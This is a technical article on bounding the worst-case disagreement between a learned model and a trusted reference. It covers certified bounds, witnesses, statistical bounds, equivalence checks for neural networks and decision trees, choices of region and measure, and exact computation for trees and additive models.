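# Bounding the worst-case disagreement between a learned model and a trusted reference

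## What maximum disagreement is and what can be said about it

The maximum deviation between two models is the largest difference between their outputs over a chosen set of inputs. It matters when a learned model has to behave like something people already trust. A lender's new scoring model should stay close to the scorecard that loan officers have used for years, and a neural network that engineers have shrunk to fit a small chip should give nearly the same answers as the original. Running both models on a test set shows how well they agree on those inputs, while the maximum deviation also covers inputs that nobody has collected.

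### The problem

A problem of this kind has four ingredients. The *model* f is the learned function under examination, and the *reference* f₀ is the trusted model, rule or program. The *region* C is the set of inputs over which the comparison runs. The *deviation measure* D takes two outputs and returns a number that is zero or larger; when the outputs are single numbers, the usual choice is the absolute difference |f(x) − f₀(x)|. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, put these together as one optimization problem:

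> maximize D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C.

M denotes the largest deviation. Some input attains it if the functions are continuous and C is closed and bounded, or if both models have only finitely many different outputs. If no input attains it, M denotes the smallest number that no deviation exceeds.

Every input in C counts equally, however unlikely it is. Wei and colleagues chose this because harmful outputs often come from inputs that nobody anticipated when collecting the data. They accept that M can therefore be more pessimistic than the application needs. A large M also does not show that f is wrong, since f may have learned a real pattern that the reference lacks. So they care as much about where the maximum occurs as about its size, because an expert can look at that input and decide which model to believe.

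### Worst case against average

The maximum disagreement can be far larger than the average. On the interval from 0 to 1, let f₀(x) = x, and let f equal f₀ everywhere except on one stretch of width one millionth, where f rises above f₀ in a triangular spike of height 1. The mean difference over the interval is the area of the triangle, half a millionth, but the maximum difference is 1, as large as the whole range of f₀.

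Suppose a tester draws 10,000 points uniformly at random. Each point misses the spike with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 0.99. In about 99 tests out of 100, the tester records no difference. Even a point that hits the spike would probably show a difference below 0.9, because the difference reaches 0.9 only in the middle tenth of the spike.

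For some purposes the average is the right quantity. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses the disagreement between two predictors on a sample of data to bound the gap between their expected losses. One application is guaranteeing that replacing an old model with a new one causes no significant drop in performance. The spiked model would rightly do well by that standard, because the spike hardly matters on average, but it does matter when even a single output that is wrong by 1 is unacceptable.

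A spike one millionth wide is an extreme case, but milder versions occur in trained models. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, use nearly flat functions with spikes to prove a limit on how fast any search for an unknown function's maximum can converge, and remark that such functions are of little practical interest. However, *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports three training runs of a prediction network whose average error on ordinary positions was at most 0.0003 bits of KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), well within the passing limit of 0.01 bits. On specially constructed cases, the largest error of each run was at least 0.25 in total variation (the biggest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event), over twelve times the limit of 0.02. The average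 and maximum errors use different measures and different inputs, so their sizes can't be compared directly, but they rank predictors in opposite order. A cruder predictor that saw only the board had a much worse average (0.0135 bits) and a better maximum (0.188).

Random testing can also miss these more ordinary errors. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) reports that one trained model had a mean error of 0.70 over randomly drawn versions of a simulated wave-based device. The largest error in 1,000 random draws was 1.19. A search for bad cases found an error of 3.23, and the true maximum may be higher.

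### Three kinds of answer

For most pairs of models, computing M exactly would take too long, so methods provide three kinds of partial information about it.

A *certified upper bound* is a number U together with a proof that the deviation is at most U at every input in C, including inputs nobody has tried. U may be far above M, because most methods prove the bound by simplifying the models in ways that can overstate the deviation but never understate it.

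A *witness* is a concrete input at which the two outputs differ by some amount L. Checking it takes one run of each model. In the field's yearly contest, when one tool reports that it has proved a property and another reports that the property fails, the organisers require the second tool to provide an input that violates it (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). They rerun that input in a fixed software environment, since rounding can change the result when a case is very close to the limit.

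The lower bound L and the upper bound U enclose the true value, so L ≤ M ≤ U. Suppose an engineer can tolerate a deviation of 0.05. An upper bound of 0.04 proves that the model stays within this tolerance, and a witness at 0.07 proves that it does not. With an upper bound of 0.09 and a best witness of 0.03, the engineer knows only that M lies somewhere between them, and has to keep computing or give up. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) introduced a tool of the same name for comparing two neural networks, which therefore has three possible results: verified, falsified and unknown. For some models, more computing time steadily narrows the gap between the bounds. The search that Wei and colleagues use for large collections of decision trees maintains a lower and an upper bound at every step, so a user can stop it at any moment and still have valid bounds.

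A *statistical bound* limits, with a stated confidence, how much of the region deviates by more than some value. It is obtained by drawing random points from C, recording the deviations, and inferring how large a share of the region could exceed the largest deviation seen. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) gives a version in terms of volume, in which at least a fraction R of the region has the desired property with probability at least 1 − δ. For the spike, if 10,000 samples show no difference, we can conclude with 99% confidence that the two functions differ on at most about 0.05% of the interval. This conclusion is correct, since they differ on only 0.0001% of the interval, but the difference there reaches 1.

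Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, point out that the basic guarantee limits how many points violate the estimated bound but not how badly they violate it. Sampling does yield a witness, the worst point drawn, but it yields a certified upper bound only if the tester knows something more about the functions.

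### Lipschitz constants, trees and networks

The extra knowledge can be a limit on steepness. A function g has *Lipschitz constant* k if |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ k·‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs, so moving the input changes the output by at most k times the distance moved. Let g be the difference between f and f₀, and suppose 10,000 test points are spaced evenly so that every input lies within 0.00005 of one of them. If g is zero at every test point and k is 2, then the difference has a certified upper bound of 0.0001 everywhere. The spike climbs from 0 to 1 over half a millionth, so its constant is 2 million, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of 100, which is valid but too loose to be useful.

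The problem is harder when k has no limit. Malherbe and Vayatis prove that for any search method, number of evaluations, margin and probability below 1, there is a function with a finite Lipschitz constant on which the method misses the maximum by at least that margin with at least that probability. A guarantee therefore requires knowledge about the functions, and the most direct source of that knowledge is the structure of the models themselves.

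A *decision tree* is the easiest structure to use. It applies a series of tests to single features, such as whether income is below some threshold, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf. The leaves divide the input space into boxes, and the output is constant in each box. A tree can contain a deviation as narrow as the spike if it has thresholds at 0.3 and 0.300001 and an odd output in the leaf between them. But anyone who goes through the list of leaves will find it, because each leaf is one entry in the list, however narrow its box. A tree's output jumps at the borders between leaves, so the tree usually has no finite Lipschitz constant, although the constant is zero within each leaf.

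A *feed-forward ReLU network* computes its output in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. One neuron in an example by Paulsen and colleagues computes max(0, 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂). For the input (4, 1) the sum is 5.5, so the neuron outputs 5.5; for (4, 5) the sum is −2.9, so it outputs 0. Each neuron is linear on either side of the point where its sum changes sign, so the whole network is made of linear pieces that join without jumps, and it has a finite Lipschitz constant.

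The spiked function is itself a small network of this type. With the spike centred at c and h equal to half a millionth,

> f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2,000,000 · [ReLU(x − c + h) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − h)].

Four neurons are enough to cause this trouble, and in a network that small a reader can still spot it in the weights. In a network with thousands of neurons, the bends combine across layers into far too many pieces to list. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that even deciding whether two such networks stay within a given distance of each other throughout a region is coNP-complete, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast on every pair.

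### One model or two

Most research on proving properties of neural networks concerns a different question, robustness, which involves only one model. In the version that Marzari and colleagues define, the sign of a single output gives the class. Given an input x₀ with f(x₀) > 0, the verifier must decide whether f stays positive on the whole box of inputs within ε of x₀ in every coordinate. A typical task in the yearly competition has one classifier of handwritten digits, one image, one value of ε and a time limit.

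Wei and colleagues observe that robustness checking is essentially their problem with a constant as the reference, so it requires only the range of f over the region. When the reference varies with the input, knowing the range of each function is not enough. Let f₀(x) = x and f(x) = x + 0.001 for x between 0 and 1. Then f₀ ranges from 0 to 1, and f ranges from 0.001 to 1.001. Someone who knew only these ranges would have to allow for a difference of 1.001, about a thousand times the true difference of 0.001, because the ranges omit the fact that both functions receive the same x.

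Paulsen and colleagues showed how much this matters in practice by comparing a network with an identical copy of itself. They joined the two into one network whose output is f(x) − f(x), then used existing single-network verifiers to try to prove that this output stays close to zero. DeepPoly could not prove this however long it ran, and ReluVal timed out after several hours. ReluDiff, which tracks the difference between matching neurons directly, needed less than a second.

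### Where the question arose

*ReluDiff* (January 2020) was built for compressed networks, whose developers could show only by testing that compression had preserved accuracy. *NeuroDiff* followed in September 2020 with tighter approximations of the difference between networks. That same year, Kleine Büning and colleagues proposed definitions of equivalence between networks, two of which *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) restates. Two networks are *ε-equivalent* if their outputs differ by less than ε at every input in the region, so checking ε-equivalence means asking whether the maximum deviation is below ε. They are *top-1 equivalent* if they always choose the same class.

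Wei and colleagues studied the problem in 2022 for a different reason. They wanted a quantitative version of the claim, which several authors had argued qualitatively, that models people can read are safer than opaque ones. Their answer is that the maximum deviation can be computed for readable models. They left the comparison of two neural networks to future work, although ReluDiff had already handled pairs with the same structure.

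The problem has since spread to new settings. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) bounds the deviation between a network and the polynomial version that replaces it when the data are encrypted. The field's shared tools have been slower to support such comparisons. For a competition benchmark called LinearizeNN, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak wanted to check that a network for steering a taxiing aircraft stays within a margin of a linear model. The competition's file format did not let the permitted output depend on the input in this way, so they passed the input through to the network's last layers and built the linear model there. The format also could not express a property of several networks at once, but according to Ladner and colleagues, version 2.0, released in 2026, can.

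## Choosing the reference, the region and the measure of disagreement

People have to choose the reference, the region and the measure of disagreement before they run any tool, because each choice can change the result. A model can match one reference exactly but deviate greatly from another. It can stay within a tolerance on one region but exceed it on a slightly larger one, and it can agree perfectly by one measure but disagree badly by another. A proof that rests on a poor choice is still valid, so people can't detect the poor choice from the result.

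### The reference

The simplest reference is a constant, such as the average prediction. Wei and colleagues want a more informative model that captures expected behaviour and is itself safe, and they suggest three sources for one.

Many fields already have their own rules. US lenders use the FICO credit score, and doctors use scores such as CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk by adding up a few small whole numbers. Thousands of practitioners have used such scores for decades and know how they behave. A learned model may well predict better, but Wei and colleagues expect experts to accept it only after examining any large deviations from the old score.

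A reference can also come from data, if experts have checked it. Engineers in semiconductor plants typically ask for a decision tree of a process such as etching or polishing. They let the tree make automated predictions only if the pressures, gas flows and temperatures it relies on make sense for that process. Wind turbine engineers know which components fail most often and can check a model trained on failure records against that knowledge.

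The remaining source is a model with a long record of testing or use. In the United States, a company that changes the learned model inside a medical device must either seek new approval from the Food and Drug Administration or show "substantial equivalence" to an approved device. Wei and colleagues propose a small maximum deviation from the approved device as evidence of equivalence. They would also accept an online shop's current recommendation model as the reference for its successor, even if nobody has looked closely at how the current model works. People trust such a model mostly because nothing has gone badly wrong so far, unlike a credit score, which they trust partly because they can read it.

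The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets three conditions for this kind of trust in a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. A company may treat a model as a "safe reference model" for a given large-scale risk, such as help with cyberattacks, if the model meets them. First, the model must have been on the market before the code was published or have passed a full risk assessment. Second, the company must know enough about the model's architecture, capabilities and safeguards. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. An older model can therefore qualify without a full assessment, mainly because it has no known problems.

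A bad reference can hide a fault, because the comparison does not reveal faults that both models share. Suppose a lender's clerks type 999999 when they do not know an applicant's income. The old model learned from those records and approves such applicants as if they were rich. A new model trained on the same records does the same, so the maximum deviation between the two is tiny. Comparing the new model with a hand-written scorecard that treats 999999 as a missing value would have exposed the fault. Wei and colleagues warn that someone could also deliberately choose a reference that makes their model look good, and they recommend openly documenting where the reference came from.

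They add that using more than one reference may help, but a model cannot stay close to all of them where they disagree. If two references give outputs 0.3 apart at some input, the model must differ from at least one of them by 0.15 or more there. It makes sense to compare the references with each other first and have experts settle the inputs where they conflict.

For some tasks, nobody can write down a full reference. General rules for driving are hard to state, but "stop or turn" is a simple rule that everyone accepts for an obstacle ahead. Wei and colleagues suggest using such partial rules to spot-check a model in selected difficult situations. The region is then limited to those situations, and the bound holds only there.

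### The region

If the region C lies inside a larger region C′, the maximum deviation over C is at most the maximum over C′. A certified upper bound on C′ therefore also holds on C, although it may be looser than necessary. A witness found in C′ counts for C only if it lies in C. This matters because the set of inputs that can occur usually has a complicated shape, and most methods work on simple shapes that only approximate it.

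*The whole input space* is a reasonable choice of region for tabular data with a few columns, but a poor one for images. Almost every possible grid of pixel values looks like static, and a large deviation on static may not matter.

*A box* gives each feature its own range and allows every combination of values. Take applicants aged 18 to 70 with 0 to 54 years of work experience, and suppose nobody starts work before 16. Experience can then be at most age minus 16, which averages 28 years over the age range, so about 48% of the box consists of impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 40 years of experience. If the largest deviation is at one of these combinations, the bound is valid but overstates the disagreement for possible applicants.

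*A union of balls* keeps closer to real data. It starts from observed inputs x₁, …, xₙ, which need no labels, and includes everything within a distance r of at least one of them:

> C = {x : ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ r for some i}.

When the radius r is 0, the region is the dataset itself, and as r grows, the region approaches the whole input space. Categories are usually encoded as features that are 0 or 1, so changing an applicant's category changes two of these features by 1. If distance is measured as the largest change in any single feature, a radius below 1 keeps every category the same as in the data point, while a radius of 1 or more lets all the categories change at once. Wei and colleagues' experiments included radii of 0.999 and 1.001, just below and above this threshold.

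Small balls around data points leave out nearly all of the input space. Suppose there are 16 features, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and consider a box that extends three standard deviations either side of the mean. Ten thousand balls of radius 0.1, which here are cubes of side 0.2, fill at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ of the box. Volume exaggerates the gap, because real inputs cluster in a small part of the box, but a new input can still easily fall outside every ball. Teuber and colleagues used boxes of up to this size for networks that classify particle jets at CERN, partly because they doubt that balls around data points describe anything meaningful. In images, for example, writing a digit one pixel further to the left changes some pixels from black to white, so the new image lies far outside a small ball around the old one. The ball does contain the old digit with every pattern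 of faint noise added, although handwriting doesn't produce such noise.

Wei and colleagues distinguish improbable inputs from impossible ones when deciding what belongs in the region. A body temperature of 27°C, which means severe hypothermia, is rare, but a medical model may be used on a patient who has it, so the region should include it. The region may also extend beyond the training data, for instance to women when the model was trained only on men. An impossible input is one that no real case could produce. In a well-known income dataset, each record lists a sex and a family role. If a wife is by definition female, no record can combine "male" with "wife", but a box over the two columns includes that combination.

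Wei and colleagues leave such constraints to future work, but constraints between categories are simple to handle. The user can run the comparison once on a box with "female" and every role except husband, and once on a box with "male" and every role except wife. The larger of the two results is the maximum over the possible combinations. In the age and experience example, dividing the ages into narrow bands, each with its own limit on experience, removes most but not all of the impossible combinations. Splitting the region also shows whether the deviation is much worse for, say, one age group than for the others.

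### Numerical measures

When the outputs are single numbers, Wei and colleagues ask that D be zero when the outputs are equal and never decrease as they move apart in either direction. They suggest symmetry, so that D(y, y₀) = D(y₀, y), if the two models should be treated alike. The absolute difference meets all these conditions. For a classifier with two classes, they compare the scores behind the decisions, because comparing the decisions only shows whether they match.

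The measured disagreement also depends on the scale of the scores. If one model puts a patient's risk of stroke at 0.001 and the other at 0.01, the probabilities differ by only 0.009, though the second risk is ten times the first. The difference between 0.500 and 0.509 is also 0.009, but hardly any doctor would care about it. On the log-odds scale, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the two differences are 2.3 and 0.04. That scale is probably better for a user who cares about rare events.

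With several outputs, the user also has to say how to combine the differences. Teuber and colleagues define ε-equivalence as a limit on a norm ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖, which measures the overall size of the differences, but they leave the choice of norm open. If ten outputs each differ by 0.1, the largest difference is 0.1, the Euclidean distance is about 0.32 and the sum of the differences is 1. A statement that two networks are "0.5-equivalent" therefore means little unless it names the norm. Software can also depart from the written definition. Teuber and colleagues found that NeuroDiff's code checks only one chosen output, usually that of the predicted class, so they had to run a separate comparison with it.

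Checking only one output can be a deliberate choice. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a full network with a circuit, a part of the network that is supposed to reproduce its behaviour on some task. It requires their scores for the correct class to stay within a tolerance of each other throughout a neighbourhood of the input. Meeting this requirement shows that the circuit reproduces that score, but not that it reaches the same decision. If the full network gives the correct class a score of 3 and another class a score of 1, while the circuit gives them 3 and 4, the scores for the correct class match exactly but the circuit picks the other class.

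### Measures based on the chosen class

Top-1 equivalence compares only the chosen classes. Neither this property nor ε-equivalence implies the other, as two examples show. In both, x runs from 0 to 1 and the reference scores two classes as f₀(x) = (x, 1 − x), so it picks the first class when x is above 0.5.

Let the new model be f(x) = (x − 0.02, 1.02 − x). Each score differs from the reference by 0.02, so the models are ε-equivalent for ε = 0.03 when the measure is the largest difference in any score. But the new model picks the first class only when x is above 0.52, so the two models make opposite decisions when x is between 0.5 and 0.52.

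Now let f(x) = (100x, 100 − 100x). This model ranks the classes exactly as the reference does at every input, so the two are Top-1 equivalent, yet their scores differ by as much as 99. The difference has consequences if anyone uses the model's confidence. The usual way to turn scores z₁, …, zₙ into confidences is the *softmax* function, which gives class i the share

> e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

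At x = 0.6, the reference has a confidence of about 0.55 in the first class, while the new model's confidence implies that it would be wrong only about once in 500 million cases. A hospital that sends doubtful cases to a doctor would send this one if it used the reference, but not if it used the new model.

Teuber and colleagues found such mismatches among networks that read handwritten digits. For some pairs of networks and some regions, the answers for ε-equivalence and Top-1 equivalence differed.

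Top-1 equivalence is also very hard to satisfy on a large region. A ReLU network's scores change continuously, so wherever the reference switches from one class to another, two classes tie at some input. The formal definition requires every top class in the reference to be a top class in the new model, so the new model must have a tie at the same input. Every decision boundary of the reference must therefore also be a boundary of the new model, and a shift of 0.02, as in the first example, is enough to break the property. Pruning a network (removing some of its neurons or connections) always changes its behaviour somewhere, and Teuber and colleagues conclude that Top-1 equivalence typically cannot be proved on large parts of the input space. Tracking the difference between the networks layer by layer does not make it easier to prove.

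### The confidence margin

Their alternative, δ-Top-1 equivalence, leaves out the inputs on which the reference is unsure. For a threshold δ of at least one half, the new model must choose the same class as the reference at every input in C where the reference's softmax confidence in some class is at least δ. The property is asymmetric because it applies the confidence threshold only to the reference, which users already trust.

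A verifier that works with linear inequalities cannot handle softmax directly, so Teuber and colleagues convert the threshold into a gap between scores. Suppose the reference's confidence in class i is at least δ. Multiplying out the softmax formula and moving the terms for class i to the left gives

> (1 − δ) · e^(zᵢ) ≥ δ · (sum of e^(zⱼ) over all other classes j).

Every term in the sum is positive, so the left side is also at least δ · e^(zⱼ) for each single class j. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

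> zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9, the right side is ln 9, or about 2.2, so when the reference is at least 90% confident, its top score exceeds every other score by at least that much.

This margin connects δ-Top-1 equivalence with ε-equivalence. If every score before softmax changes by less than ε, the lead of one class over another shrinks by less than 2ε. A certified upper bound below 1.09 on the change in any single score therefore proves 0.9-Top-1 equivalence, because changes that small can't erase a lead of 2.2. Such a bound isn't necessary, since two models may be δ-Top-1 equivalent with much larger differences in their scores.

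With two classes the conversion is exact, since a lead of ln 9 also implies a confidence of at least 0.9. With more classes it admits some inputs on which the reference is less confident than δ. Suppose there are ten classes, and the top score leads the other nine by exactly ln 9. The softmax terms are then in the ratio 9 to 1, and the confidence is 9/(9 + 9), or only 0.5. The formula that Teuber and colleagues derive for the lowest confidence admitted gives these values:

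| Threshold δ | Required lead | Lowest confidence admitted, 2 classes | 5 classes | 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.991 |

The extra inputs make the check stricter than necessary, so a proof remains valid. But a counterexample may be spurious, because the reference's real confidence at that input may be below δ. In 62 of 1,600 comparisons of particle-jet networks with five classes, the first counterexample found was spurious. Further search found a genuine one in 52 of those and none in the other 10.

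A proof of δ-Top-1 equivalence can also be uninformative. If the reference's confidence never reaches 0.9 in the region, every model is 0.9-Top-1 equivalent to it, including one that always picks the wrong class. As δ approaches 1, the property covers fewer inputs. In some tests by Teuber and colleagues, the best result was a proof for δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, which they call an extremely limited guarantee. A report of δ-Top-1 equivalence should include an estimate of how often the reference's confidence reaches δ on realistic inputs.

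Models that sometimes decline to answer raise a similar problem. Wei and colleagues give each refusal a fixed deviation d, less than the largest possible deviation, so that a model gets some credit for refusing when it is uncertain. But if d is below the user's tolerance, a model that refuses every input passes the test, so the test also needs a limit on the share of refusals.

### From a small deviation to safety

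Most people who compute a maximum deviation want to conclude that the new model is safe. To see what this takes, let S(x) be the set of outputs that would be acceptable at input x, and let U be a certified upper bound on the deviation. The argument has four premises:

1. The reference is safe on the region: f₀(x) is in S(x) for every x in C.
2. Its safety survives changes of size U: every output within U of f₀(x) is also in S(x).
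3. The region covers deployment: every input the model will meet is in C.
4. The bound applies to the model actually deployed.

If all four premises hold, every output in deployment is acceptable, so anyone who doubts that conclusion must doubt at least one of the premises.

The argument assumes that the reference is safe, but a good record supports this only for inputs that have already come up, and the region deliberately includes others. The best reply is to use a reference that people can read in full. An expert can check every output of a tree with eight leaves, including the outputs for patients or borrowers who have never appeared. Nobody can do this for a large network that has merely been in service for years. With such a reference, we can conclude only that the new model stays within U of the reference, whatever faults the reference has. That may satisfy a regulator who has already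 approved the reference. Under the EU code, if a reference loses its trusted status, the company has six months to find another one or to put the newer model through every requirement it had skipped.

A model that stays close to a safe reference may still be unsafe near a decision threshold. If a lender approves applicants who score above 0.5, a change from 0.51 to 0.49 turns an approval into a refusal. But if the bound U is 0.04, only applicants whom the reference scores between 0.46 and 0.54 can receive a different decision from the model, and the lender can send those to a person. Where decisions matter more than scores, δ-Top-1 equivalence similarly leaves doubtful cases out of its guarantee, so someone can handle them separately. For controllers, small errors can build up, because each action affects the next input.

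Repeated updates weaken this premise further. If each of ten updates stays within 0.02 of the version before it, the last version can be up to 0.2 away from the original. Keeping the original as the reference avoids this. The EU code has a comparable safeguard, which allows a new model to serve as a reference only after a full assessment. A model that was only partly assessed because of its similarity to another does not qualify.

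The bound holds only for inputs inside the region, so the region should cover the inputs the model will receive in deployment. Nobody can list all of these in advance, and last year's data may be a poor guide to next year's. A wider region helps, but it makes the bound looser and harder to compute. A better approach is to check each input when it arrives. For a box, this takes two comparisons per feature, and for a union of balls around data points, it takes a search for the nearest data point. If an input falls outside the region, the system can use the reference's output, which makes the deviation zero, or pass the case to a person. The model's output is then used only where the bound holds. This check doesn't catch inaccurate inputs that still lie inside the region, such as a reading from a broken sensor.

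**The bound should hold for the deployed model.** The analysis usually concerns a mathematical function, while the user runs a program that other software has converted, optimised and placed on particular hardware. According to Teuber and colleagues, none of the network-comparison tools available to them came with a principled argument that rounding errors could not invalidate its results. One option is to verify the conversion too. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) does this with a tool called Emerge, which compares the two programs' networks of operations and uses validated rewriting rules to establish which parts compute the same thing. If the deployed program can still differ from the analysed function by up to U′, the triangle inequality gives a total bound of U + U′.

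Another reply is to check individual runs after the fact. *TAO* (2025) describes a scheme in which someone who doubts a result can recompute a disputed operation and check whether any number differs from the original by more than a theoretical limit on rounding error. If one does, the party that ran the model must prove that its error was within the limit, or lose the dispute. If none does, a committee repeats the operation and applies tighter limits based on measured errors. This can catch a provider who runs a different model from the one promised, if the difference is large enough to detect. But it covers only the runs that somebody challenges, and it gives no bound over a region.

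### Similarity as a legal argument

The safety chapter of the EU code uses a version of this argument, though without a bound. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. Such a company may call a new model "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model if the company foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible error), and the company knows of no difference between the models that could materially increase the risk. The company then does not have to publish a summary of its safety report or have independent outside experts evaluate the model for that risk.

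The measure is one-sided. A drop of any size is acceptable because higher scores on these tests mean more dangerous abilities. The measure also relies on totals, which can hide disagreement. Two models that each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly may fail on entirely different questions, in which case they disagree on 400. Equal scores therefore put no limit on the difference at any particular input. The code partly makes up for this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information. It also ties each comparison to a single version of a model, so a result for one version does not automatically carry over to a fine-tuned one. Still, the evidence comes from a sample of tests and from what the company knows, so it is much weaker than a certified upper bound.

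### What to do about a large deviation

None of the four premises holds in reverse, so a large deviation is only a reason to investigate. If the large number is an upper bound, the next step is to look for a witness. If there is a witness, someone should check that it describes a possible case before asking which model is right.

A large deviation can be the fault of either the new model or the reference. Suppose the reference is a tree that gives every applicant in one leaf a 65% chance of approval, while the right figure varies from 20% to 90% within that leaf. A perfect model would have a maximum deviation of 0.45 from this reference, and a model with a smaller one would be less accurate. In their mortgage study, Wei and colleagues found one large deviation that an expert might blame on the new model and another that might show the reference to be too crude. They therefore oppose choosing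 between models by minimising the maximum deviation. If the expert corrects the reference, the comparison has to be run again, because the old bound does not apply to the corrected version.

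## Exact computation for decision trees and additive models

We can compute the maximum deviation exactly for decision trees and additive models, usually with little computation, because a tree divides the input space into boxes with one output each and an additive model handles each feature separately. Forests and boosted ensembles, which combine many trees, keep only part of this advantage.

### Two decision trees

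Suppose the model is a tree with L leaves and the reference is a tree with L₀ leaves. Every input lands in exactly one leaf of each tree, and those two leaves fix both outputs. The deviation therefore has at most one value per pair of leaves, and there are at most L × L₀ pairs. Wei and colleagues reduce the whole problem to

> M = the largest D(yₗ, y₀ₘ) over all pairs of leaves (l, m) that overlap inside C,

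where yₗ and y₀ₘ are the outputs of the two leaves.

Checking whether two leaves overlap is easy because each leaf is a box, and two boxes overlap if their ranges overlap in every feature. If the region C is a box, the check also includes its ranges. If C is a union of balls and distance means the largest change in any single feature, each ball is also a box, and the overlap between the leaves must intersect at least one of these boxes.

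As an example, let the reference predict 0.2 if x₁ is at most 5 and 0.7 otherwise. The model predicts 0.9 if x₁ exceeds 6. Otherwise it predicts 0.1 if x₂ is at most 3 and 0.4 if not. Two leaves and three leaves make six pairs:

| Where the leaves overlap | Reference | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 5, x₂ ≤ 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| x₁ ≤ 5, x₂ > 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| nowhere (x₁ ≤ 5 and x₁ > 6) | 0.2 | 0.9 | – |
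| 5 < x₁ ≤ 6, x₂ ≤ 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | **0.6** |
| 5 < x₁ ≤ 6, x₂ > 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| x₁ > 6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The maximum deviation is 0.6, and any input in that overlap, such as x₁ = 5.5 and x₂ = 2, is a witness. A program that skipped the overlap check would include the pair that no input can reach and report 0.7, which is a valid upper bound but has no witness. The check should also account for the type of each feature. If x₁ were a count and the model's threshold were 5.5 instead of 6, no whole number would lie between the two thresholds, and the maximum would fall to 0.2.

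Two 1,000-leaf trees need at most a million comparisons, which an ordinary computer makes in seconds. The method assumes that every test in the tree concerns a single feature. A test such as 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 7 produces leaves that are not boxes, and Wei and colleagues exclude trees with such tests. A *rule list*, a chain of if-then-else statements, counts as a tree if each condition concerns one feature.

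If the leaves contain classes instead of numbers, the same enumeration decides whether two trees always agree. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) instead used a simplified logical formula for each tree, and found many trees with identical decision logic among the near-optimal trees for four datasets. Producing such a formula is NP-hard, so the running time can grow very quickly with tree size. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) showed that two trees can be compared without these formulas, by checking pairs of paths in polynomial time.

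McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, improved the comparison in two ways. First, their check accounts for how thresholds on the same continuous feature are related, so it rules out inputs where x₁ is both at most 5 and above 6. A check that treated "x₁ ≤ 5" and "x₁ ≤ 6" as unrelated yes-or-no questions could miss that two trees are equivalent, and on several real datasets such cases made up a substantial share of the equivalent trees. Second, they reduced the computation needed to compare a large collection. Their program keeps a list of inputs on which the trees seen so far give different patterns of answers. It runs each new tree on that list and makes a full leaf-by-leaf comparison only if the answers match those of an earlier tree, so each new tree needs at most one full comparison, however many trees came before it.

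### Additive models

An *additive model* gives each feature its own score and adds the scores. In the notation of Wei and colleagues,

> f(x) = g⁻¹( f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d) ),

where d is the number of features and each fⱼ is a curve for one feature. The *link function* g relates the output to the sum. If g(y) = ln(y / (1 − y)), the sum is a log-odds and the output is a probability. Logistic regression is the case in which the curve for every continuous feature is a straight line.

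Inside a box, each feature can take any value in its range whatever the others do. The largest possible sum is therefore the sum of the largest scores:

> max over x in the box of Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) = Σ (max over xⱼ in its range of fⱼ(xⱼ)).

The smallest sum can also be found by minimizing each feature's term separately. With 20 features whose curves have 10 flat steps each, there are 10²⁰ combinations of steps but only 200 steps to examine. A straight line needs to be checked only at the two ends of its range, and a categorical feature only once per category. If every curve is about equally complex, the total computation time grows in proportion to the number of features.

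We compare an additive model with a reference tree one leaf at a time. The reference has a constant output y₀ within each leaf. Wei and colleagues assume that g is increasing and invertible, so a larger sum always gives a larger output. If D also never decreases as the outputs move apart, the worst input in the leaf has either the largest or the smallest possible sum. A reference with L₀ leaves therefore requires 2L₀ sums over a box.

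Suppose a leaf of the reference predicts 0.7, and the model has two features whose scores within that leaf range from −1 to 0.5 and from −2 to 1. Their sum ranges from −3 to 1.5, which corresponds to probabilities from 0.05 to 0.82. The largest deviation in the leaf is 0.65, where the model predicts 0.05.

If the reference is also additive, f − f₀ can be additive too, and two sums then give its maximum and minimum over the whole region. This requires the stricter assumptions that the link function is the identity and that D depends only on the difference between the outputs. Two logistic regressions satisfy these assumptions on the log-odds scale but not on the probability scale. Equal gaps in log-odds can correspond to very different gaps in probability, so the worst input on one scale may not be the worst on the other.

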